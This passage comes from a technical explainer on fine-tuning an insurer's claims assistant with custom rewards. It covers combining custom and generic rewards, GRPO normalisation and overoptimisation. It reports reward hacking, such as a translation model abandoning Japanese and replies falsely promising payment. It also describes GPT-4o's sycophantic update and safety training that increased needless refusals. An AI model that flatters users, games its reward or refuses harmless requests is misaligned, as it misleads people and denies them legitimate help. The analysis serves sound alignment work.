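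Thonet and colleagues propose keeping the data on the user's own device, which protects the profile but not the messages. They also recommend telling users which features influence the assistant and letting them switch some off. They warn that anyone who holds such profiles could use them to manipulate people, for instance in an election. At the insurer, a profile could show that a handler prefers sending claimants blunt replies, and a manager might use that in a performance review. Before it collects any comparisons, the insurer should decide who can see the profiles and when to delete the underlying choices.

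### Whether accuracy on pairs predicts the result of training

All the accuracies above measure how well a reward model ranks existing responses. The insurer needs to know whether training on the score will produce better replies, and the evidence that ranking accuracy predicts this is mixed.

*Elephant in the Room* (2024) trained policies with several reward models using PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and found that better reward models led to better policies, as judged by both humans and GPT-4. *RewardBench 2* found this only among low-scoring reward models. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced similarly good policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

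In *Personalized RewardBench*, the two responses in each pair differ mainly in whether they meet one user's criteria. The paper reports that scores on this benchmark predict the quality of trained policies considerably better than scores on earlier benchmarks of personal reward models. This is another reason for the insurer to test on pairs where the generic reward is wrong.

Rezk and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked in reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds the reward to the model's score for each possible next token. They measured how often this combined score ranked the user's preferred response first. On Reddit summaries, the correlation between reward-model accuracy and this result was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means that both measures give the same ranking. One method predicted 76.8% of choices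 on its own but only 50% to 55% when combined with the language model, which scored 62% to 65% without any reward.

Their result may overstate the problem for fine-tuning, because guided decoding scores unfinished responses, while most reward models learn from complete ones and GRPO scores complete ones. But the researchers also found that putting similar examples of a person's past choices in the prompt can work better than a personal reward, and this simpler option is worth trying first for an individual user. They had models write titles for academics' abstracts and compared them with the titles the academics had chosen. With 7-billion-parameter models, prompting with examples beat the best personal reward by about 3 points on a measure of shared words.

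Accuracy is not enough to judge a reward model, because it measures only whether the better response scores higher, not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can therefore improve the policy faster. The best choice also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate one policy's responses much more clearly than another's. The proof concerns basic policy gradient training, so it applies less directly to GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group.

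Errors also differ in the harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings don't harm training, and a few even help. For example, if a reward model scores a useless reply above a slightly better one, the mistake hardly matters when the policy almost never produces either. The researchers adjusted accuracy for the harm each error does. The adjusted measure usually predicted the trained model's quality better than unadjusted accuracy did, though its correlation with quality was sometimes weak.

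So the insurer can reject a reward model for low accuracy, but a lead of two or three points is a poor reason to choose one. It could take its best two or three candidates, train the policy briefly with each, and have handlers compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. It should not choose by the reward reached in training, because each reward model has its own scale. In *Elephant in the Room*, the policy with the lowest average reward during training was the best, and the one with the highest was the worst.

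## Keeping general standards alongside the custom reward

Whichever grader it builds, the insurer will probably use it to fine-tune a chat model that developers have already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The usual objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from that starting model, so in theory training adds the new preference to the old one, even though the custom reward replaces the generic reward.

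### Replacement as addition

Let p0 stand for the model's probabilities before any preference training, g for the generic reward and c for the custom reward. If developers trained the model as well as possible on g, with a KL penalty of strength b1, the resulting chat model has these probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1:

reference = p0 × exp(g / b1)

The insurer uses this chat model as its reference model and trains it on c with a penalty of strength b2. Dividing the training objective by b2 and rearranging it gives a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy and a target, reference × exp(c / b2). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the target itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the reference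 model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Substituting the first formula into the target gives

tuned model = p0 × exp(g / b1 + c / b2)

The generic reward still affects the model, although the insurer never calculated it. Training p0 directly on c + (b2 / b1) × g, with a penalty of b2, would give the same result, so the general standards keep a weight of b2 / b1.

The table shows the effect on the four replies about the flooded kitchen if p0 makes them equally likely and b1 is 0.5. The generic and custom scores are from the earlier example.

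| Reply | Reference model | b2 = 5 | b2 = 0.5 | b2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and warm, promises payment | 43.8% | 41.6% | 23.5% | 0.2% |
| B: right clause, much general advice | 29.3% | 29.6% | 28.7% | 3.1% |
| C: two sentences, right clause | 16.1% | 17.6% | 35.0% | 93.5% |
| D: clause number only | 10.8% | 11.1% | 12.9% | 3.1% |

With b2 at 0.5, the two rewards count equally. Reply D gets 12.9%, whereas training p0 on the custom reward alone would have given it 24.4%. The general training makes a bare clause number less likely, even though the insurer's grader scores it fairly well. As b2 shrinks, the custom reward increasingly outweighs the general one.

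*Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for policies that take many actions in sequence. It concludes that the penalty balances the old task's reward against the new task's, in addition to preventing drift. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a related method to correct a policy whose original reward is unknown, including one that learned by imitation.

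### Where practice departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the reference model is exactly optimal for some generic reward, and that the insurer's training also reaches its optimum. Real chat models go through several stages of training, and developers stop each one early. The generic reward may also have had little to do with insurance, in which case the reference model has no reliable preference about insurance to keep.

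Wang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots already trained to run forwards, adding a new reward and training them further with a KL penalty. In theory, this should have maximised the sum of the old and new rewards. It worked for a cheetah-like robot whose new reward penalised bending one leg, and its total reward rose from 5,357 to 5,419. But a four-legged robot with a new reward for moving sideways almost stopped running forwards. Its old reward fell from 4,581 to 369, and its total fell from 4,875 to 4,019. Explicitly training that robot on both rewards gave a total of 6,185. The researchers attribute such failures to starting policies that did not meet the formula's assumptions.

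For language models, the evidence is more encouraging. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on one preference and then on another, using direct preference optimisation, which has the same KL-penalised optimum. The model produced by the first round was the reference model for the second. They measured a margin, which is how much more the model favours preferred responses over rejected ones than it did before either round.

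Their figures allow a rough test of whether the margins add. If the formula holds, the margin after both rounds of training, in either order, should equal the sum of the margins from training on each preference alone.

| Preference measured | Trained on it alone | Trained only on the other | Sum | Both, this one first | Both, this one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (other: helpful) | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
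| Helpful (other: harmless) | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| Verbose (other: coherent) | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| Coherent (other: verbose) | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |

Adding the separate effects of each type of training comes close to predicting most of the results. Helpfulness lost 69% of its margin when harmlessness training followed, but the sum predicts nearly all of that loss, because harmlessness training on its own also lowered helpfulness. Only coherence, when trained first, ended clearly below the prediction. The test covers one model and measures the probabilities of existing responses, so it does not show what the model would write.

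Many GRPO projects depart further from the formula by setting the KL penalty to zero. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. General standards survive only because training stopped before that point or because the custom reward happens to be consistent with them.

GRPO also weakens the penalty when there is one. It divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but not the penalty, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying the penalty by that standard deviation. The custom scores for the kitchen replies have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the β of 0.04 in DeepSeek's original recipe acts like a β of about 0.01. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on route planning for self-driving cars, warns that this division can distort priorities that designers expressed through the size of their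 rewards.

An insurer that cares about a general standard should therefore not rely on the penalty alone to preserve it.

### Four ways to combine rewards

The simplest explicit method is a weighted sum. Suppose the insurer weights its custom reward at 0.8 and a generic reward at 0.2. One reply says, "You're all set, so go ahead and book the repairs," although nobody has assessed the claim. The insurer's grader doesn't detect this indirect promise and gives the reply 0.95, while the generic reward model gives it 0.10 for misleading the policyholder. An honest but slightly long reply gets 0.70 from the insurer's grader and 0.95 from the generic model.

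false promise: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

honest reply: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75

The reply with the false promise gets the higher combined reward. The honest reply would score higher if the generic weight were above 0.23, but that threshold would be different for another pair of replies. As with the weighted rubric, a high enough custom score can make up for a failure on general standards.

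A pass-or-fail condition prevents this. If any reply with a generic score below 0.5 gets 0, the honest reply scores 0.75 and the other scores 0. Korbak and colleagues describe the ideal version for a chatbot that must never curse, which sets the probability of every response containing a curse to 0 and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged.

But the same condition would reject reply C, the two-sentence answer the insurer wants, because its generic score is only 0.4. Training would then favour reply B, with its pages of general advice. A threshold of 0.3 would keep reply C and still reject the false promise. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so the insurer can only choose a threshold by looking at real replies on both sides of it. A condition based on a narrower grader, such as one that checks only for false or unsupported statements, would be easier to set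 and defend.

Conditions can also leave training without a signal, because responses that all fail a condition get the same score. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a yes-or-no safety reward on harmful prompts and found that half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. To provide a signal, they also trained on a written safe answer. The insurer could do the same with a reply written by a claims handler.

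Another option is a constraint with a learned penalty. The insurer sets a minimum for the average generic score, say 0.5, and trains on

reward = custom + λ × (generic − 0.5)

The multiplier λ starts at 0. After each batch, the training code raises λ if the average generic score is below 0.5 and lowers it if the average is above 0.5, but never to less than 0. In the example, the honest reply gets a higher combined reward than the false promise once λ passes 0.29. If the average stayed at 0.40 and each update added half the shortfall, or 0.05, λ would pass 0.29 after six updates.

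This method finds a weight automatically, but it protects only the average score. Nine replies that score 0.95 and one false promise that scores 0.10 average 0.865, which is still above the minimum. The method therefore suits a standard such as general helpfulness better than a rule that allows no exceptions. *SPO* (2024) applies a related idea to training in rounds, with constraints meant to preserve the preferences from earlier rounds. It builds these constraints into its loss instead of adjusting a multiplier.

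The table compares the scores under these rules, with λ at 0.5 for the learned penalty.

| Rule | False promise | Honest reply | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Same sum, but 0 if generic is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Same sum, but 0 if generic is below 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Learned penalty | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The insurer can also combine models instead of rewards. It trains one copy on the custom reward and then averages each of its parameters with the same parameter in the general model:

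mixed = (1 − α) × general + α × custom

Trying several values of α doesn't require training again. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared this kind of parameter averaging with KL penalties of three strengths. A stronger penalty partly reduced the loss of earlier abilities, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between those abilities and the new preference. But averaging doesn't guarantee any particular behaviour. If one model never promises payment and the other often does, their average may still promise it sometimes.

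The insurer needs a condition for false statements, just as it does for promises. A weighted sum is good enough for qualities it is willing to trade against one another, such as warmth and brevity.

Conditions also help set priorities when one requirement is much easier to meet than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. It quickly learned to be brief, sacrificing correct answers, and halving the weight on length changed little. The researchers then rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. With their own training method, this raised accuracy on competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The insurer could likewise reward a short reply only if it cites the right clause.

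### When the reward with the larger spread takes over

In GRPO, a reward affects training only to the extent that its scores differ within a group, so a generic reward with a weight of 0.2 may not have a fifth of the influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for unrelated rewards, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward with the smaller spread has almost no effect on training.

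In one experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, and the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One output was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

One remedy is to normalise each reward separately. Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, calculates an advantage for each reward, adds the advantages using the chosen weights, and then rescales the totals across the whole batch. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed the same calculation without the rescaling.

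The table applies both methods to the kitchen replies, with weights of 0.8 for the custom reward and 0.2 for the generic one. The middle column multiplies the generic reward model's ratings by ten, so reply A gets 9 instead of 0.9. The GDPO figures leave out the final rescaling.

| Reply | GRPO, generic scores from 0 to 1 | GRPO, generic scores ten times larger | GDPO, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
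| A: promises payment | −1.28 | 1.02 | −0.86 |
| B: much general advice | −0.06 | 0.63 | −0.05 |
| C: two sentences, right clause | 1.52 | −0.05 | 1.01 |
| D: clause number only | −0.18 | −1.60 | −0.10 |

Changing the scale makes GRPO reinforce the reply that promises payment, even though the weights still favour the custom reward four to one. GDPO gives the same advantages on both scales. This difference matters because reward models produce scores on arbitrary scales, while rubric scores usually run from 0 to 1.

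GDPO also preserves some distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two replies, one of which earns neither reward. If the other reply earns one reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it earns both, GRPO gives exactly the same advantages. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so meeting both requirements produces a stronger signal. (These figures divide by one less than the number of replies when calculating the standard deviation.)

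GDPO's results are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, and its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training an image model on only general appeal or only faithfulness to the prompt made it worse at the other, while training on both with GDPO improved both. But *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO and GRPO on programming with seven rewards, and their average scores differed by 0.2 points or less for three of four model sizes. GDPO scored 1.6 points higher on the largest model.

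Separate normalisation can also do harm, because the differences in spread it removes sometimes carry information. GRPO can turn a difference of a hundredth of a point into a large advantage, and GDPO can do this for each reward, even when the total scores differ widely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler method that made the extra rewards conditional on correctness. The collection attributes plain GDPO's failure to normalising each of five rewards, which diluted the main signal.

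*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with GDPO. A requirement that the model already meets almost perfectly keeps its full weight, so small differences on it can rank a less correct reply above a more correct one. The proposed method multiplies each weight by how far the average score is from the maximum. If the insurer's generic reward averages 0.9 and its custom reward 0.5, the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.02 and 0.40. In mathematics, this improved the harder goal in 12 of 15 comparisons with GDPO. But it would be a poor way to treat a general standard such as honesty, because it removes most of the weight protecting that standard once the model behaves well. The researchers note that nothing in the method requires the model to keep what it has already learned.

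As a simpler first step, the insurer should score a few hundred groups of replies before training, multiply each reward's within-group standard deviation by its weight, and compare the results. If the result is larger for the generic reward than for the custom reward, the stated weights are misleading.

### The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

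The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

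This is what we would expect from the mathematics of combined rewards. OpenAI did not say which training algorithm it used, but in GRPO, adding a reward reduces the influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same, because the advantages in a group always have the same overall spread. If a developer adds an unrelated reward with the same weighted spread as the original, the original reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71. It falls to 0.5 if the new reward tends to favour what the original penalises and the correlation between the two is −0.5.

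The episode shows the risk of using approval as a custom reward. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked a response when they read it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A policyholder with a flooded kitchen would probably give a thumbs-up to a mistaken promise of payment and discover the mistake weeks later. If the insurer uses approval at all, it should ask for ratings after the claim is settled, or count them only for replies that have passed its checks for accuracy and promises.

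User approval was also a poor test of the result, because it cannot reveal that a model has become too eager to please. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automatic evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

The case is weaker evidence against custom rewards in general. OpenAI added the ratings to its existing rewards, and they came from a huge public user base rather than one organisation with written requirements. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI still describes such feedback as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

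### Whether every reward should include general standards

Some developers keep general standards in every reward because a custom grader only checks what its designers thought of. A generic reward reflects judgments on a much wider range of conversations, so it can catch a misleading reply that the insurer's rubric misses. Specialised work can also call for general safety training. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on harmful requests in medicine, finance and law. Adding a general safety reward after supervised fine-tuning lowered the average harmfulness of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 1.71 to 1.53, on a scale from 1 to 5.

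The argument against keeping general standards is that they can interfere with training for the task. Giving the generic reward a larger weight would bring back the preference for long, warm replies that the insurer wanted to replace. If the insurer also keeps a strong KL penalty, the generic preference counts twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward.

Safety rewards can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues trained four models with ordinary GRPO on a safety reward and tested them on XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous. Needless refusals rose from 0.4% to 25.6% in one model, from 1.2% to 6.4% in another, and by less than two points or not at all in the other two. An insurance assistant gets many questions like these, such as whether a policy covers a fire the customer started by accident.

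When a fine-tuned model refuses safe requests, the cause is often a gap in the reward. Kim and colleagues based their reward on the estimated risk of the response, so a refusal could score nearly 1 whatever the question was. They also tried subtracting 0.3 for refusing a safe request. A refusal that would have scored 1.0 then scores 0.7, which is less than the 0.9 given to a useful answer with a risk of 0.1.

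Chen and colleagues went further and used different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. They also applied the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, where the original model's behaviour was worth keeping. Together with their other changes, this reduced needless refusals in the worst-affected model to 0.4%, the same as before training. Its average error rate on the safety tests, which counts both harmful responses and needless refusals, was 6.3%, compared with 16.1% for ordinary GRPO.

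Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to include general standards. The insurer has good reason to keep honesty and safety in its reward, as narrow conditions that a short, plain reply can meet, but little reason to add a generic overall quality score unless its handlers agree with that score when it differs from their rubric.

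## Running the training and choosing when to stop

Once the insurer has chosen a reward, it can start training. A run repeats one short cycle many times. The hardest decision is when to stop, because the reward usually keeps rising after overoptimisation has begun.

### What happens in a run

Besides the 200 baseline questions, the insurer keeps about 100 questions out of training as a validation set to check how the run is going. The model trains on the rest.

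In each step, the training code samples replies to a batch of questions, scores them, and updates the model, as in the flooded-kitchen example. Every few steps, the code also runs the model on the validation questions, without training on them, and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model at that step.

In a log that OpenAI published from a real job, one step took 12 minutes: about 4 for generating replies, nearly 7 for the update and under 2 for validation. At that speed, the job's 20 steps would take about four hours. Customers can pause a job, test the latest checkpoint and then resume it.

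### Selecting, ranking or reinforcing

The simplest way to use a reward requires no training. In best-of-n selection, the model generates n replies to every question and the insurer sends the one with the highest score. This changes which replies policyholders see, so it has a KL divergence of its own, given approximately by

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

That is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 replies and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

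*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) calculates the highest average reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. The paper then tests four methods on summarising and on answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL divergence. GRPO, DPO and PPO (the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies) stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

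But best-of-n needed almost 10,000 replies per prompt to approach the limit at the highest KL divergences. The comparison also measured the reward, not what people thought of the replies. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-n, although it moved much further from the starting model to get there.

Best-of-16 is a good first test for the insurer because it requires no training. If handlers don't prefer the selected replies to ordinary ones, the grader is probably at fault. If they do prefer them, training can build some of that improvement into the model, so it needs to generate only one reply per question instead of 16.

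A second option is to tune on ranked samples. The model generates several replies to each question, and the grader ranks them. The insurer then either fine-tunes the model to imitate the best replies or runs DPO on pairs of good and bad ones. As with standard DPO, a fixed set of samples becomes outdated as the model changes.

Tuning on ranked samples also doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with DPO and two similar methods. When the KL penalty was weak, the models did best about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted which models would write the best summaries. An insurer that uses DPO therefore has to check the model's replies during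 training, as it would with GRPO.

GRPO is a reasonable default for reinforcement learning with a custom grader, since it doesn't need PPO's additional network. PPO makes more sense when scoring is slow or costly, because it can learn from a single reply per question. Most experiments on overoptimisation used PPO, so their exact numbers may not apply to GRPO.

### Estimating the gain before training

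Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to predict a reward's effect from the starting model's replies. They weight each reply by e^(reward/β) and take the weighted average of any other measure of quality. This gives the average quality, by that measure, of a model trained as well as possible on that reward.

Suppose the insurer's handlers give the four replies about the flooded kitchen marks of 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, an average of 0.40. With β at 0.2, the custom scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of 2.7, 12.2, 90.0 and 20.1, and the weighted average of the marks is 0.66. Weights based on the generic scores give an average of 0.22. Training on the custom reward should therefore raise the handlers' average mark, while training on the generic one should lower it.

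Four replies are far too few for a real estimate. The Apple researchers typically needed several hundred replies per prompt, and more when β was small. Handlers can't mark that many, but the insurer could have a strong judge model mark them and check a sample by hand. The estimate will probably be too high for GRPO, which doesn't reach the optimum, but it is an easy way to compare two candidate graders.

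### The settings that matter

The most important settings are the learning rate, the number of steps, the number of replies per question and the KL coefficient β. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives a full set for PPO: a learning rate of one millionth, 256 replies per round, a clipping limit of 20% and 3,000 steps. OpenAI notes that larger batches tend to make training more stable when there is enough data to fill them.

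The insurer can try several combinations in short runs and abandon the bad ones early. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a trial when the KL divergence grows too fast for several steps in a row, or when the training reward keeps falling or stays at zero. These rules catch unstable runs but not overoptimisation, in which the reward looks healthy.

If the KL penalty holds the model back too much, the insurer can either lower β or keep it and periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that replacing the reference model worked better. The insurer should be careful, though, because each replacement also weakens the link to the original chat model, including its general standards.

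### Why quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on overoptimisation. Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgments, so the OpenAI researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model's scores to check whether the responses had really improved.

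The proxy score went up throughout, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two curves. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors limit that improvement. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a / (2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b, so the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

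With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, also invented, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats. It then falls to 0.79 at 100 nats and to zero at 148 nats.

Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The formula for reinforcement learning reaches zero when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. If the insurer's run followed the same curve and peaked at step 100, it would have lost all its gain by about step 270.

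Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 replies, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable, especially close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite. Rafailov and colleagues later found that this curve also fitted their results for DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

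The gold score falls behind the proxy for two reasons. The first is noise. If half the variation in the insurer's scores came from random error, a reply that scored 2 points above average would on average be only 1 point better. Noise makes the gain smaller than it looks, but it doesn't make quality fall. The second reason, and the main cause of any fall in quality, is that the reward model is scoring replies unlike any it learned from. For example, a reward model trained only on replies of 60 to 300 words may learn that shorter is better and keep rewarding brevity in replies of five words.

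A weak KL penalty magnifies these errors. In the exact solution of the training objective, if the grader overrates a reply by 0.3, the reply's probability relative to other replies is e^(0.3/β) times what it should be. That factor is 1.8 when β is 0.5 and 20 when β is 0.1.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the KL penalty helped surprisingly little. A stronger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. An insurer still has a separate reason to use a penalty, which is to preserve general standards.

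Larger proxies led to higher peaks. Making the language model larger hardly changed where the peak was. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Their loss on new pairs was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655. These reward models all started from language models that had not been trained to judge responses. An insurer that adapts an existing reward model, or fits a dozen weights to readable criteria, can learn something from fewer comparisons.

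The gold model is also only a substitute for people. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 replies, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 replies, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34, as expected with overoptimisation. Of 30,000 replies, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge. The experiment measures the gap between the two reward models, but there is a further gap between the larger gold model and what people want.

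### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The argument treats training as choosing the best item from a random selection. Suppose the quality of responses follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data say nothing about any others. If a fraction p of those responses is relevant to a new question, the policy can at best pick the best of about 2pM candidates. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average no more than √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A similar argument limits the gain from a KL divergence of K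 nats to √(2K). Together they give

gain ≤ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))) standard deviations

The table shows this limit with an assumed p of 0.01. The middle column is the KL divergence above which the limit stops rising.

| Comparisons | Useful KL divergence (nats) | Upper limit on gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 3.46 |
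| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |

Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons doubles the cost of the data but raises the upper limit by only 0.20 standard deviations. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the limit, but they make it harder to approach.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of replies at which best-of-n gave the highest true score. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95% to 96% when realistic noise changed a third of the labels. Without noise, a straight line explained only 48% to 57%.

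This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of the logarithm. The researchers also fitted each curve's height and steepness to the data, so they tested its shape but not the limits in the table. They enlarged the dataset by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered just two questions. An insurer with 600 comparisons would spread them over hundreds of questions and might do considerably better.

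The KL divergences in the table also apply to best-of-n and to an idealised form of KL-penalised training, but the researchers didn't train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses many more nats for the same improvement. Coste and colleagues reached 8.4 nats by choosing the best of 12,500 replies, while some of their PPO runs went beyond 150. Having 1,000 comparisons is therefore not enough reason for the insurer to stop a GRPO run at 3 nats.

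The rule is still useful to someone with little data. First, p matters as much as M. If the insurer's questions are so similar that p is 0.1, 1,000 comparisons give the same limit as 10,000 would with a p of 0.01. Nobody can measure p directly, but a reward model for burst pipes and storm damage should need much less data than one for every kind of insurance. Second, a small dataset supports only a small change to the model, so the insurer should save checkpoints often and expect to use an early one. Third, after the first few thousand comparisons, handlers' time is probably better spent improving the rubric or checking replies from the trained model.

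Gao and colleagues also estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, and collecting new comparisons to train a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the gain. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 3.03. The researchers did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good on the changed policy's replies as the first was on the original policy's.

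### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Overoptimisation exploits the errors of one reward model. Several reward models trained separately, called an *ensemble*, will make somewhat different errors, so a high score from all of them is better evidence than a high score from one. The insurer has to decide how to combine the scores.

Suppose three reward models score one reply 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. The first reply has the higher average, but its 0.1 may be the accurate score.

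| Rule | Disputed reply | Agreed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Combined formula, β = 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Every rule except the plain average prefers the reply on which the models agree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the other rules are special cases or approximations of a single formula:

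combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

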